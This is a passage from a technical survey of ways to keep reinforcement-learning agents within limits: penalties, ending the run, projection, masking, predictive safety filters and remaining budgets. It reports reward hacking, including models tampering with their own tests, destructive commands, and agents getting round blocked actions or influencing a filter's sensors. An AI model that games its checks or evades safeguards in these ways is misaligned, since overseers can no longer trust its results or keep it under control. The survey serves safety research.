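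They then changed the reward for this model. A correct solution still earned 1 and a failed test 0, but passing the test by cheating earned 1 − p. With p set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, cheating fell below 20%, and the share of correct solutions recovered and kept rising. Instructions not to tamper with the test also reduced cheating, but the stricter version reduced the share of correct solutions to zero.

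The penalty also reduced cheating on programming problems outside the training task. Khalifa and colleagues used another language model to judge which of the solutions that passed the visible tests had cheated. As they increased the penalty, the share judged to be cheating fell from 38% to 15% on one set of problems and from 14% to 3% on a harder one. The judge's agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial.

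These penalties are mild, because cheating still earns more than failing honestly. If the model can solve a puzzle with probability q, an honest attempt earns q on average and cheating earns 1 − p. With p = 0.25, cheating earns more on every puzzle that the model solves less than 75% of the time, and with p = 0.75 on those it solves less than 25% of the time. The penalty probably worked because the model became good enough at most puzzles for honest attempts to earn more. Some of the remaining cheating may come from puzzles that it could not solve. The best result came from removing the cheating examples before training, with no penalty. Cheating stayed near zero and correct solutions reached about 78%.

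Li and Shi tested penalties on computer administration tasks from TerminalBench, a benchmark in which the model issues real commands. A fixed set of rules flags destructive commands, such as deleting a database. Over five training runs for each method, the model committed 3.71 violations per episode when only success earned a reward, and 0.66 when violations also carried a penalty. The penalised model issued about 13 productive commands per episode, compared with about 4, so it had not become passive. In simpler administration and customer-service tasks, the full method, which also included credits for compliance and a few demonstrations, cut violations from nearly every episode to almost none without lowering success much.

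In both studies the check was much harder to exploit than a camera or a dirt sensor. Khalifa and colleagues compared the answer with the original puzzle and point out that comparing the returned files with the originals would catch the same cases. The rules in Li and Shi's experiment examined each command together with the state before it ran. The model could rewrite the test that gave the reward but not the check that imposed the penalty. Violations were also definite acts that occurred often during training and were penalised each time, so the model had many chances to learn from them.

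Li and Shi also replaced the exact rules with the model's own judgement of whether it had broken them. In a customer-service task, this judgement caught every violation, but about 6% of its alarms were false. After training with it, the agent still committed 0.94 violations per episode, compared with 0.38 under the exact rules, and completed no tasks. Li and Shi call the exact rules decisive in every run, but the success figures are less clear. Under the exact rules, the success rate averaged 0.33 over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.47, which is what one complete success and two complete failures would give.

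Even when violations are detected reliably, the penalty may be too small to deter them. On TerminalBench the model completed only about 10% of tasks with the penalty and 12% without it, so violations can rarely have helped it to succeed. The experiment shows that a penalty can remove harmful habits that bring little reward. It is weaker evidence about violations that could earn a capable model more reward, and Li and Shi describe testing more capable models as an important next step. Their rules also had to be written by hand, and the model receives no penalty for a destructive command that matches none of them.

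### Ending the run on a violation

A designer can end the run when the agent breaks a rule, instead of deducting a fixed amount. The agent then loses the reward it would have collected in the rest of the run. Suppose the small task repeats indefinitely with a discount factor of 0.9 per step. Staying at the limit is worth 3.5/(1 − 0.9) = 35. An action of 4 earns 8 and ends the run, so the agent does better to comply. If the designer doubles all rewards, the two values become 70 and 16 and the agent still complies, whereas a fixed penalty could become too small.

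Ending the run after a violation deters the agent only if it would lose future reward. If the run lasts exactly ten steps, the agent complies for nine and chooses 4 on the last, when it has no future reward to lose. If the agent expects mostly penalties from the remaining steps, it even has a reason to violate the constraint, since ending the run avoids them. Ending the run does not solve the problem of rare violations either. In Besanson's example, a violation already ends the run, but the safe action never earns anything, so the agent still prefers the risky action at exactly the same odds.

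Termination can still suppress behaviour effectively. Simulations of walking robots commonly end a run when the robot's torso drops below a set height, mainly to avoid wasting time on robots that have fallen. Dharna and colleagues report that when researchers removed this rule while searching for varied ways of walking, the robot immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground.

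A gentler version, called *constraints as terminations*, treats each violation as ending the run with a probability that grows with the size of the violation. This is equivalent to discounting later rewards more heavily when calculating the return. In the repeated small task, always choosing 4 is worth less than staying at the limit once the probability of termination exceeds about 14% per step.

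*Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to train a simulated spacecraft to grip tumbling debris with two arms and bring it to rest. The paper identifies a weakness in how the method measures violations. The method divides each violation by a scale based on the largest violation of that constraint anywhere in the task. If the largest violation is 100, a violation of 2 during a delicate phase produces only 2% of the maximum termination probability, so the constraint has almost no effect there.

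To fix this, the researchers split such a constraint into a loose limit that always applies and a tight one that applies only during contact, each with its own scale. With a separate scale of 4, the same excess of 2 would produce half the maximum probability. The resulting policy succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 simulated trials and stayed within its limits on force and collisions. When they used a single constraint instead, it failed as they had predicted.

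Constraints as terminations is a method that falls between a penalty and a hard constraint. It cuts off the rewards that follow a violation, but the violating action still reaches the environment.

For one problem, Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues limited the action directly. The spacecraft was supposed to move up to the debris before gripping it, but the arms could seize it from a distance and pull it in. A penalty could discourage this but not rule it out, so their software multiplies the arm commands by a factor that suppresses movement while the debris is far away. In their tests, the grip became unreliable only when they removed both this factor and a related adjustment to the reward. Either measure alone was therefore enough to keep the grip reliable for the policies they trained, but only the factor restrains the arms whatever the policy has learned.

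## Ways to build a limit into the policy's output

In the small task, one line of code enforces the hard constraint by executing the smaller of the raw action and 1. Most limits, however, involve several quantities. Suppose a machine has two motors that can each draw between 0 and 3 kilowatts, and a power supply that delivers at most 3 kilowatts in total. An action is a pair of power draws (a₁, a₂), and the feasible set is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3).

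### Clipping and projection

Clipping handles each component separately. If component i must lie between ℓᵢ and uᵢ and the network outputs âᵢ, the executed value is

aᵢ = min(uᵢ, max(ℓᵢ, âᵢ))

Clipping each component takes almost no computation and keeps every component in its range, but it cannot enforce a limit on a combination of components. For example, the raw action (3, 2) passes through unchanged because both numbers lie between 0 and 3, and the motors draw 5 kilowatts in total.

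Projection executes the point of the feasible set that is closest to the raw action:

a = the x in C(s) that minimises ‖x − â‖²

For a single linear limit w·a ≤ b, the solution is

a = â − max(0, (w·â − b)/‖w‖²)·w

For the power supply, w is (1, 1) and b is 3. The raw action (3, 2) exceeds the limit by 2 and ‖w‖² is also 2, so projection subtracts 1 from each component and the agent executes (2, 1).

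With several limits there is usually no such formula, and the software has to solve a small optimisation problem at every step. Enforcing the limits one after another does not always give the closest permitted action. For example, if the raw action is (5, 1), clipping gives (3, 1) and the formula then gives (2.5, 0.5), which is permitted, but the closest permitted action is (3, 0).

The solver can also fail when the raw action is very far from the feasible set. To prevent this, Kasaura and colleagues first compressed each component of the action into its own range and then projected the result. The executed action still satisfies every limit, but it may not be the feasible action closest to the network's original output.

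Projection works best when the feasible set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two permitted actions stays inside the set. Each raw action then has only one closest permitted action. But if a robot has to pass an obstacle by steering at least 1 to the left or right, a raw action of 0.01 projects to 1 and one of −0.01 projects to −1, so a tiny change in the network's output can reverse the steering direction. Markgraf and colleagues assume convexity, which they consider a mild requirement because designers commonly replace a complicated safe set with a simpler convex one inside it.

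The closest permitted action is not always the best one. Suppose the reward for the two motors is −(a₁ − 3)² − 4(a₂ − 2)², which is highest at (3, 2). Projecting that point gives (2, 1), with a reward of −5, while the best permitted action is (1.4, 1.6), with a reward of −3.2. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) discuss this problem in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* for Q-learning, where the agent has no policy network and takes the action with the highest value estimated by its critic. They recommend searching for that action within the feasible set instead of choosing first and projecting afterwards. A policy network that trains with the projection in place can in principle learn to compensate, for example by outputting (2.4, 2.6), which projects to (1.4, 1.6).

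### Squashing and scaling towards the inside

Squashing replaces the sharp corner of clipping with a smooth curve. For a range from ℓ to u, the executed action is

a = ℓ + (u − ℓ)·σ(â), where σ(â) = 1/(1 + e^(−â))

The sigmoid function, σ, maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, maps any number to one between −1 and 1, and Kasaura and colleagues describe it as the common choice in existing software. Squashing an action with either function, like clipping, acts on each component separately and cannot limit a weighted sum of them. The squashed action also never reaches the ends of the range. If the small task also had a lower limit of 0, a raw action of 3 would execute as 0.953 and earn 3.36 instead of 3.5, and reaching 0.99 would take a raw action of about 4.6.

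For limits on combinations, the designer can choose a point c inside the feasible set and pull infeasible raw actions straight towards it. Let b be the point where the ray from c through the raw action â leaves the set. The method called *α-projection* leaves a permitted action alone and executes b in place of any other:

a = c + min(1, ‖b − c‖/‖â − c‖)·(â − c)

With linear limits, b has an explicit formula, so this step needs no solver. The set can be non-convex as long as the line from c to every permitted action stays inside it. The designer also needs a suitable c for every state. Kasaura and colleagues used the centre of the largest ball that fits in the set, and stored these centres during training because computing them repeatedly took too long.

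They also propose *radial squashing*, which uses the same ray but compresses all distances along it:

a = c + tanh(‖â − c‖/‖b − c‖)·(b − c)

For the two motors, let c be (1, 1). The following raw actions all lie on one ray from c, and only the first is permitted.

| Method | Raw (1.5, 1.25) | Raw (2, 1.5) | Raw (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | (1.5, 1.25) | (2, 1.5) | (3, 2) |
| Projection | (1.5, 1.25) | (1.75, 1.25) | (2, 1) |
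| α-projection | (1.5, 1.25) | (1.67, 1.33) | (1.67, 1.33) |
| Radial squashing | (1.42, 1.21) | (1.60, 1.30) | (1.66, 1.33) |

After clipping, two of the actions still exceed the limit. α-projection maps both infeasible raw actions to the same executed action. Projection also merges raw actions, but along a different direction, so (4, 3) is also mapped to (2, 1). Radial squashing maps the three raw actions to three different executed actions, which helps the learning signal, but it also changes the raw action that was already permitted, and its outputs never quite reach the limit.

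In another construction, the network outputs a weight for each corner of the feasible set, and the agent executes the weighted average of the corners. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so the average always lies inside the set. Equal weights on the three corners of the triangle give (1, 1). The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of action components, and a box with 20 components has more than a million. Kasaura and colleagues left this method out of their comparison because of this growth and because the method is hard to adapt to limits that change with the state.

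### Bounded distributions and learned mappings

A random policy can stay within a range if its distribution has no probability outside that range. The usual example is the *Beta distribution*, whose density between 0 and 1 is proportional to

x^(α−1)·(1 − x)^(β−1)

The network outputs the parameters α and β of a Beta distribution instead of a mean and a spread, and the software rescales each draw from between 0 and 1 to the required range. For a motor with a range from 0 to 3, α = 8 and β = 2 give draws with a mean of 2.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.36, all within the range. Clipping a Gaussian also keeps actions within the range, but it concentrates probability at the limits because every draw beyond a limit is replaced by the limit itself.

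Two separate Beta distributions still allow the motors' combined power to exceed 3 kilowatts. A *Dirichlet distribution*, which draws positive shares that sum to 1, avoids this. The software can draw three shares, multiply each by 3 kilowatts, assign the first two to the motors and leave the third unused. This works for a fixed limit on total power, but standard distributions rarely match an irregular feasible set.

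For irregular sets, a designer can train a second network to map a simple space onto the feasible set. *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* does this with a *normalising flow*, a network that is invertible by design, so different inputs always give different outputs. The policy outputs a point z in the simple space and the flow converts it into an action f(z). Before the agent starts to learn, the flow trains on random points and states to minimise the average of

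λ·V(f(z)) − log|det J|

Here V is the total amount by which the action breaks the limits, and det J measures how much the flow stretches the space around z. The first term pushes actions into the feasible set. Without the second term, the flow could send every point to almost the same permitted action.

Because the flow learns the limits from a penalty, its output can still break them. The penalty weight λ is 1,000 in all the experiments, so in the distribution the flow imitates, an action that breaks a limit by 0.001 is still about 37% as likely as a permitted one. The researchers therefore add a projection after the flow to make the constraint hard, and the flow reduces how often the projection has to correct an action.

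A network can also learn to imitate the projection. *FAITH* (2026), designed for systems with many action components, trains a network that takes a proposed action and outputs a corrected one. Training rewards small corrections and penalises violations of a safety condition, with a penalty weight that rises over time. At every step, a single pass through this network replaces a computationally intensive optimisation. However, the safety condition comes from a learned critic, and *FAITH* claims the properties of an ideal filter for the trained network only up to learning errors.

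### Masking discrete choices

When the agent chooses from a list, the software can delete the forbidden options before the draw. A policy network for such a task outputs a number zⱼ, called a logit, for each option. With a mask mⱼ that is 1 for permitted options and 0 for forbidden ones, the probability of option j is

π(j) = mⱼ·e^(zⱼ) / Σ mₖ·e^(zₖ)

Without a mask, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Masking the third option changes them to 0.73, 0.27 and 0. The first option remains e times as likely as the second, because masking multiplies the probabilities of the permitted options by the same factor.

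*Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024) calls masking straightforward for discrete actions and gives vehicle routing as one successful use. The main drawback is that the software has to check every option in every state. Masking therefore can't be used for continuous actions unless the designer first reduces them to a list, and such lists grow quickly. A robot with six joints and ten torque levels for each has a million combinations.

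*Grammar-constrained decoding* applies the same idea to language models. A language model generates text one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word. At each step, the software masks every token that would make it impossible to complete the text under a given grammar, such as the syntax of a data format. Finished text is always valid, but a length limit can cut the text off before it is complete.

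The masks also change which valid texts the model tends to write. Suppose a model starts with token A 90% of the time and with token B 10% of the time. Everything it would write after B is valid, but only 1% of what it would write after A is. Both tokens can lead to valid text, so the software masks neither, and 90% of the constrained outputs start with A. If the software instead let the model write freely and discarded the invalid texts, only 0.009/(0.009 + 0.1), or about 8%, of the remaining texts would start with A. Discarding preserves the relative probabilities of the valid texts, but in this example it takes about nine attempts on average to get a valid text.

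A designer can sometimes choose the agent's options so that none needs a mask. *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) gives the agent a finite list of control laws for a small aircraft and lets it switch between them freely. The laws share a *Lyapunov function*, which assigns a number to each state and can be used to prove that the aircraft stays in a prescribed region whichever laws the agent chooses, without any filter. The proof applies to the nominal model, so the researchers tested the effects of wind, sensor noise and delays separately, in simulation.

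### From a limit on outcomes to a set of actions

All these methods need to know which actions are permitted. If the limit concerns an outcome, the designer has to work this out from a model of the system. The heat balance that Chen and colleagues use for buildings is a model written by hand. *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* learns one from data instead. It assumes that the cost in the next state is roughly

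c(s′) ≈ c(s) + w(s)·a

and fits w(s), a neural network, to transitions that a random policy produces. Requiring the predicted cost to be at most zero gives a linear limit on the action.

Looking one step ahead is often not enough. Suppose a cart is d metres from a wall and moves at v metres per step. At each step the agent picks a number a between −1 and 1, and then

v′ = v + a

d′ = d − v′

The cart must never pass the wall, so d must not fall below 0. With d = 6 and v = 4, an action of +1 satisfies this limit on the next step, but the cart ends that step 1 metre from the wall, moving at 5 metres per step, and can no longer avoid a crash. Braking as hard as possible from the start moves the cart 3, 2 and 1 metres and stops it exactly at the wall, so −1 is the only safe action.

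To permit only actions that keep the system safe at all later steps, the designer needs an *invariant set*, a set of states from which some permitted action always leads back into the set. For the cart, it contains the states in which the remaining distance is at least the braking distance

D(v) = (v − 1) + (v − 2) + …

where the sum includes only positive terms. The feasible set C(s) then consists of the actions that lead to another state with d ≥ D(v). With d = 12 and v = 4, these are the actions from −1 to 0.4.

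A *control barrier function* expresses the same idea as an inequality. It is a function h that is zero or positive in the states the designer accepts, and it restricts the agent to actions for which

h(s′) ≥ (1 − κ)·h(s)

for some κ between 0 and 1. For the cart, h = d − D(v) works. With κ = 1, the inequality only requires the next state to be in the invariant set. With κ = 0.5, the cart may use up at most half of its remaining margin in one step, so at d = 12 and v = 4 the highest permitted action falls from 0.4 to −0.25. The choice of h matters, because with h = d and κ = 1 the inequality becomes the one-step check that led to the crash.

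The cart's invariant set has a simple formula, but most systems' invariant sets do not. In *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) write that computing the set exactly is generally intractable for nonlinear systems and that numerical approximations weaken the guarantee. Researchers therefore compute a simpler set in advance, plan during operation, or combine the two.

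For some of their tasks, Markgraf and colleagues compute invariant sets in advance and represent them as *zonotopes*, symmetrical convex shapes that a computer can store compactly. For each proposed action, they predict the set of all states that could follow under bounded disturbances, and require this whole set to fit inside the invariant set. If it doesn't fit, the projection replaces the action.

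In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*, Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026) also do the heavy computation before training. Model predictive control is a standard engineering method that uses a model to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. They run it offline to find the combinations of state and action from which the system can still respect its limits. They aim to exclude states past what they call the "point of no return", where a violation is inevitable. During training and operation, a filter projects each raw action onto this precomputed set, so the system does not have to plan within a fast control loop.

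They tested the method on a nonlinear laboratory device with one degree of freedom and report successful exploration and stable learning. The system's small size makes this a favourable case. A table storing the set with 100 values per variable would need a million entries for a device with a position, a speed and one action. The simulated quadrotor in Markgraf and colleagues' experiments has six state variables and two actions, so its table would need 10¹⁶ entries.

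A *predictive safety filter* avoids the table by planning during operation. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), the filter passes an action on only if it can guarantee safety at a chosen level of probability, and otherwise changes it as little as possible. The plans define the safe set implicitly, so the designer avoids offline computations that grow exponentially with the number of state variables, but the filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. It also needs a good model of the system. These models usually rely on physical equations or Gaussian processes (a statistical method), which Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues see as an obstacle to applying the filters to larger systems. Their *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) uses groups of neural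 networks instead.

A simpler filter tests one fallback plan instead of searching for the best one. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes such a filter for a simulated car. The filter simulates the proposed action followed by a fixed fallback policy, and allows the action if the car reaches a known safe state, such as standing still, within a set time. Otherwise it executes the fallback action. This needs no optimisation but can change the action more than projection does. If the policy proposes +1 when the cart is at d = 12 and v = 4, projection reduces the action to 0.4, while a filter with full braking as its fallback executes −1.

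*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines advance computation with simulation. The designer certifies only a small invariant set and a controller that keeps the system inside it. A learned policy is meant to steer the system into this set from outside, and the filter accepts a state only if, in simulation, the policy brings the system safely into the set within a time limit. The learned policy doesn't need to be certified, because if it steers badly, the filter accepts fewer states. But every simulation still relies on the model.

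### A filter inside the policy or inside the environment

During training, the critic evaluates the raw action if the designer treats the filter as part of the environment, and only the executed action if the filter is part of the policy. In the small task, the first critic learns that a raw action of 2 earns 3.5, while the second learns that an executed action of 1 earns 3.5.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both designs. Filtering turns any policy over raw actions into a policy over permitted actions, with the same states and rewards. Conversely, every policy over permitted actions can be produced by filtering some policy over raw actions. Even the training updates are identical for algorithms that use a stochastic policy and a critic that predicts the return from the state alone. The two designs may record different actions, but this doesn't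 affect the critic because it doesn't take actions as input.

For deterministic policies the updates differ. A filter in the environment leaves the learning algorithm unchanged, and the software only has to compute the filtered action. A filter in the policy also requires the derivative of the executed action with respect to the raw one:

∇J = E[ ∂Q/∂a · ∂a/∂â · ∂â/∂θ ]

The middle factor can be zero, which stops learning. It also takes a lot of computation. In Markgraf and colleagues' experiments, improved versions with the filter in the policy took 3 to 12 times as long as those with the filter in the environment. The gap was smallest in a navigation task, where the solver only had to check whether an action lay in a given set, and largest where it had to fit a set of predicted states inside another set.

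Mixing the two designs works poorly. Kasaura and colleagues tested a baseline from earlier work that trains the critic on executed actions but uses it to evaluate raw ones. The critic has no data on infeasible actions, so its estimates for them are unreliable. On a simulated robot arm with a circular limit on its two torques, this baseline reached an average reward of −4.65, compared with 17.81 when the critic trained on raw actions as well.

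Both designs also need the filter after training. A network trained with a filter may still output infeasible raw actions, because the filter kept those actions from being executed during training and the network could not learn from their consequences.

### Empty sets and unfinished solutions

With d = 5 and v = 4, the cart crashes even if it brakes fully, so no action is permitted and there is nothing to project onto. Masking also fails when every action is forbidden, because its formula then divides by zero. Gros et al. and Markgraf et al. both restrict their analysis to states with at least one safe action. An exact invariant set keeps the system in such states if it starts in one and behaves as the model predicts. A disturbance outside the model can still push it out, so the software needs a fallback action.

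One option is to relax the projection by minimising

½‖a − â‖² + κ·(amount of violation)

This problem always has a solution. Its penalty is exact, like the one that works for the small task, so a large enough κ gives the ordinary projection whenever a permitted action exists. When none exists, the solution is an action that breaks the limit only slightly, which for the cart means full braking. How large κ must be depends on how far the raw action is from the feasible set. For the two motors, κ must be at least 1 when the raw action is (3, 2) and at least 23.5 when it is (25, 25). Compressing raw actions into a bounded range first therefore also limits how large κ must be. The learned filter in *FAITH* also gives an output when no action meets its safety condition. In such states the limit is no longer a hard constraint.

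A fallback can also be prepared while the system is still safe. A planning filter can store its latest complete plan and continue with it if it finds no new one. Lunardi and colleagues study planners that may fail to find a solution at some steps, and show that a *safe-abort* strategy can still ensure safety if the planner's safe set lies inside a suitable invariant set.

A solver that runs out of time may also return an action outside the feasible set. Many solvers approach the answer gradually, some from outside the set. If the solver for the two motors stops at (2.05, 1.05) on its way to (2, 1), the total is 3.1 kilowatts, which exceeds the limit. The software can repair this by moving the point towards the interior point (1, 1) until it reaches the limit, at about (1.95, 1.05). The repair needs only a short formula, so the software can apply it after every solver call.

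*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the filter as a neural network whose layers reproduce the steps of an optimisation solver, and learns the network's parameters by reinforcement learning. The network performs a fixed amount of computation each time it runs, so its running time is predictable. The paper provides a safety certificate for the trained filter, but only for systems with linear dynamics.

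## Why a limit on the output resists circumvention, and when it does not

A designer who builds a limit into the policy's output relies on three premises:

1. The feasible set C(s) contains only acceptable actions.
2. Whatever the policy's parameters are, the executed action lies in C(s).
3. Training and the agent's own actions can change the parameters, but not the set, the filter that enforces it or the measurements that the filter uses.

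If all three are true, optimisation cannot make the agent execute a forbidden action, because every parameter value that gradient ascent can reach leads to an acceptable action. In the small task, the agent executes 1 whether training pushes the raw action to 4 or to 4,000.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves a version of this argument for whole runs. No matter how a learning algorithm changes the policy during training, the filtered runs never leave the safe set. The proof assumes that the safe set is not empty, that every run starts inside it, and that a perfect filter exists and stays the same over time. It assumes nothing about how well the algorithm learns, so a stronger optimiser doesn't weaken the guarantee. A stronger optimiser would, however, be better at finding the weak points of a penalty.

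In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best action is the one that leads to the most reward. With projection, the agent may execute a different action. For example, even if the agent earns more reward the more power the two motors draw, the limit a₁ + a₂ ≤ 3 keeps their combined draw at or below 3. Some people who worry about pure reward maximisation have suggested hard constraints of this kind as an alternative.

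A penalty, by contrast, only makes policies that violate the constraint less attractive, so an agent can still be unsafe during training. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) note in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this is especially likely early on.

In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) compared a penalty with a hard constraint on four simulated tasks, in which an agent has to move a ball or a spaceship to a target without touching the walls. For the penalty, they deducted reward whenever the agent came too close to a wall, and tried six definitions of "too close". Under all six, a significant share of test episodes ended in a collision. For the hard constraint, they fitted a linear model of how each action changes the distance to the walls, and projected every raw action onto the set of actions that were safe according to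 the model. In ten training runs on each task, the agent never hit a wall.

The comparison favours the projection in two ways. Dalal and colleagues varied where the penalty applied but not its size, so a larger penalty might have done better. They also fitted the linear model to 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task. Those episodes could end in a collision, so the projection prevented collisions during training partly because the agent had been free to collide beforehand.

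### Permitted actions with the wrong result

A filter has no effect on an action that the designer forgot to forbid. Suppose a designer tries to stop a room from overheating by switching off the heating coil above 24 °C. In the heat balance that Chen and colleagues use, the supplied air also carries heat. With a room at 24 °C, supplied air at 35 °C, k = 0.1 and no drift, an airflow of 1 brings the room to 25.0 °C with the coil off, and an airflow of 2 brings it to 25.8 °C. If the reward is higher when the room is warm, the agent will learn to use the airflow instead of the coil.

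The AI alignment essay *nearest unblocked* argues that this problem is foreseeable whenever designers try to exclude bad behaviour case by case. When an action is blocked, a search that chose it for its consequences will often find a similar action with the same consequences. The essay mostly discusses penalties, but *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes the same problem for an agent that maximises its reward subject to constraints. Making the constraint hard doesn't help, because the agent gets around it without breaking it.

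Circumvention is harder to rule out in more complicated domains. In noughts and crosses, a designer who forbids the centre square can check every other square and confirm that none is equivalent to it. In a domain with many ways to reach the same result, the designer cannot list them all, but a limit on the result covers more of them than a limit on one of its causes. The polygon that Chen and colleagues compute limits airflow and heat together, so it would prevent an agent from using airflow to get around the limit, but only as well as their model predicts the temperature.

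The agent can also exploit errors in the reward without leaving the set. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) studies this problem for language models that improve by raising a score. Wahi proves that restricting a system to a smaller class of policies cannot increase the *largest possible* gap between the score and the true quality of its work, because every policy in the smaller class also belongs to the larger one.

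Forbidding an option can still widen the gap between score and true value that training reaches. Suppose option X has a score of 10 and a true value of 10, while option Y has a score of 9 and a true value of 0. An unrestricted agent chooses X. If the designer forbids X because it breaks some other rule, the agent chooses Y. The largest possible gap remains 9, but the actual gap rises from 0 to 9.

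Wahi also gives an example with five possible outputs, which is a calculation rather than an experiment with a language model. The most common output has a true value of 0 but a score of 0.9. Wahi limits how much the probabilities of the outputs can change, as a stand-in for what a change of prompt might do. Within this limit, the changes that raise the average score most take it from 0.75 to 0.87, but they lower the average true value from 0.31 to 0.04. The limit does not help because the system already produced the overrated output half of the time.

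Wahi thinks that a constraint that covers an exploit can sometimes remove it more directly than a penalty on changes in behaviour. For example, a model that cannot read the stored answers to a test cannot copy them, however much copying would raise its score. But a check guarantees only the property it tests, so a program that rejects every output in the wrong format may still accept nonsense in the right format.

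### Limits that accumulate over steps

A limit of 1 on each action allows a total of 10 over ten steps. If the designer also wants the total to be at most 3, no fixed limit on single actions expresses this exactly. A limit of 0.3 is safe but rules out an action of 1 even when the agent has used none of the total. A limit of 1 is safe only for the first three steps.

The remedy is to make the remaining budget R part of the state. If actions cannot be negative, the feasible set becomes

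0 ≤ a ≤ min(1, R)

and R falls by a after each step. The agent can then never use more than 3 in total. With the reward of the small task, using 1 on each of the first three steps and nothing afterwards earns 10.5, and using 0.3 on every step earns 11.55. The filter permits both, so the agent can learn from the reward how to spread its budget.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows that the remaining budget is the only information about the past that the agent needs. Once the budget is part of the state, a policy that depends only on the present state can be optimal, even if the limit on total damage must hold in every run. When the remaining budget is zero, any further damage breaks the limit.

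The agent may also need to save some of the budget. Suppose the machine needs at least 0.2 on every step to keep running. If the agent uses 1 on each of the first three steps, it has nothing left for the fourth, and the feasible set is empty. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) avoids this by computing in advance whether each remaining budget is enough to finish safely, and removing the actions that would leave too little. The agent can then use 1 on the first step, but at most 0.4 on the second. If it uses the full 0.4, it must use exactly 0.2 on each of the remaining eight.

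A limit can remain a penalised constraint even when the remaining budget is part of the state. *Sauté RL* tracks the budget in the same way, but changes the cost that the agent minimises instead of removing actions, so an agent that has used up its budget can still exceed it. Knowing the remaining budget does help the agent learn when to be careful.

Dividing the remaining budget by the number of remaining steps gives a cost threshold for filtering actions at each step. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) proves that total cost stays within the budget, apart from a small numerical allowance, if the thresholds sum to no more than the budget. This condition is stricter than necessary. With a budget of 3, ten steps and an agent that incurs no cost, the thresholds rise from 0.3 to 3 and sum to about 8.8.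 Total cost still stays within the budget because no threshold is larger than the remaining budget.

Tomashevskiy tested the method on four simulated driving tasks with changing traffic, using the same trained policy with and without the filter. The filter reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. Collisions could still occur for two reasons. The filter limits a cost based on the distance to other vehicles, which is only a proxy for collisions. And when it rejects an action, it chooses the available action with the lowest predicted risk, even if that risk exceeds the threshold. Tomashevskiy's guarantee assumes that an action below the threshold always exists and that the estimated cost is accurate.

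### Filters that let forbidden actions through

Even when the set is correct, the software may execute an action outside it. If the set is empty, as it is when the cart is already too close to the wall, any fallback action breaks the limit. Approximations in the filter can also lead to an action outside a non-empty set.

The projection that Dalal and colleagues use has a simple formula because they assume that at most one limit matters at a time. The software calculates the size of the correction each limit requires and applies only the largest correction. For the two motors, suppose the raw action is (5, 1). The limit of 3 on the first motor requires a correction of size 2, and the limit on total power requires a correction of size 1.5. The software therefore executes (3, 1), which draws 4 kilowatts from a supply that delivers 3. Dalal and colleagues considered their assumption reasonable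 because an agent is usually closest to a single obstacle, and they report no problems near corners. In the motor example, the error occurs whenever the raw action gives one motor over 3 kilowatts more than the other and gives the other more than zero.

Other filters search for a permitted action and may not find one. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes a filter for robots that takes a fixed number of gradient steps towards a nearby action that a learned critic rates as safe. If the filter finds none, it uses a learned fallback policy's action. The filter always produces an action in time, but the guarantee is only as good as the critic and the fallback policy.

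Rounding is usually less serious. A solver that stops once its error is below 0.000001 may return 1.000001 instead of 1, which makes no difference to a motor. But if the limit applies to a total over a million steps, the same error can add up to a whole unit. The designer can prevent this by enforcing a limit that is tighter by the solver's tolerance.

### Influence on the filter's measurements

The filter has only an estimate of the true state. For the cart at d = 12 and v = 4, the highest safe action is 0.4. If the true distance is only 11 metres, the highest safe action is 0.2. A filter that relies on the wrong reading permits 0.4, and the cart then has a metre less than it needs to stop, even with full braking from the next step on.

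*GUARDIAN* (2026) handles errors of this kind with a filter for systems that estimate their state with a neural network. The filter assumes that an attacker can change each observation only by a limited amount. It uses this limit to calculate the range of states consistent with the observation, and it allows an action only if the action is safe in all of them. If the distance reading can be wrong by 1 metre, such a filter has to treat a reading of 12 as 11 and allow at most 0.2. The guarantee depends on the assumed limit, so it would not hold if the error were 2 metres.

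Optimisation makes sensor errors more dangerous than their average size suggests. A sensor that is wrong in 1% of situations may seem reliable, but if the error lets the agent earn more reward, training favours policies that bring those situations about. Suppose a controller earns reward for saving energy, and a filter is meant to keep the room at 20 °C or more. If the thermometer hangs next to the air outlet, short bursts of warm air raise its reading before they warm the room. The filter applies the limit to that reading, so it permits less heating than the room needs, and the controller can earn more reward by learning to produce the bursts.

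*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analyses how an agent may earn more reward by influencing the observations used to calculate it than by doing the intended task. A filter that uses the same observations has the same weakness. Giving the filter separate sensors that the agent's actions can hardly affect helps.

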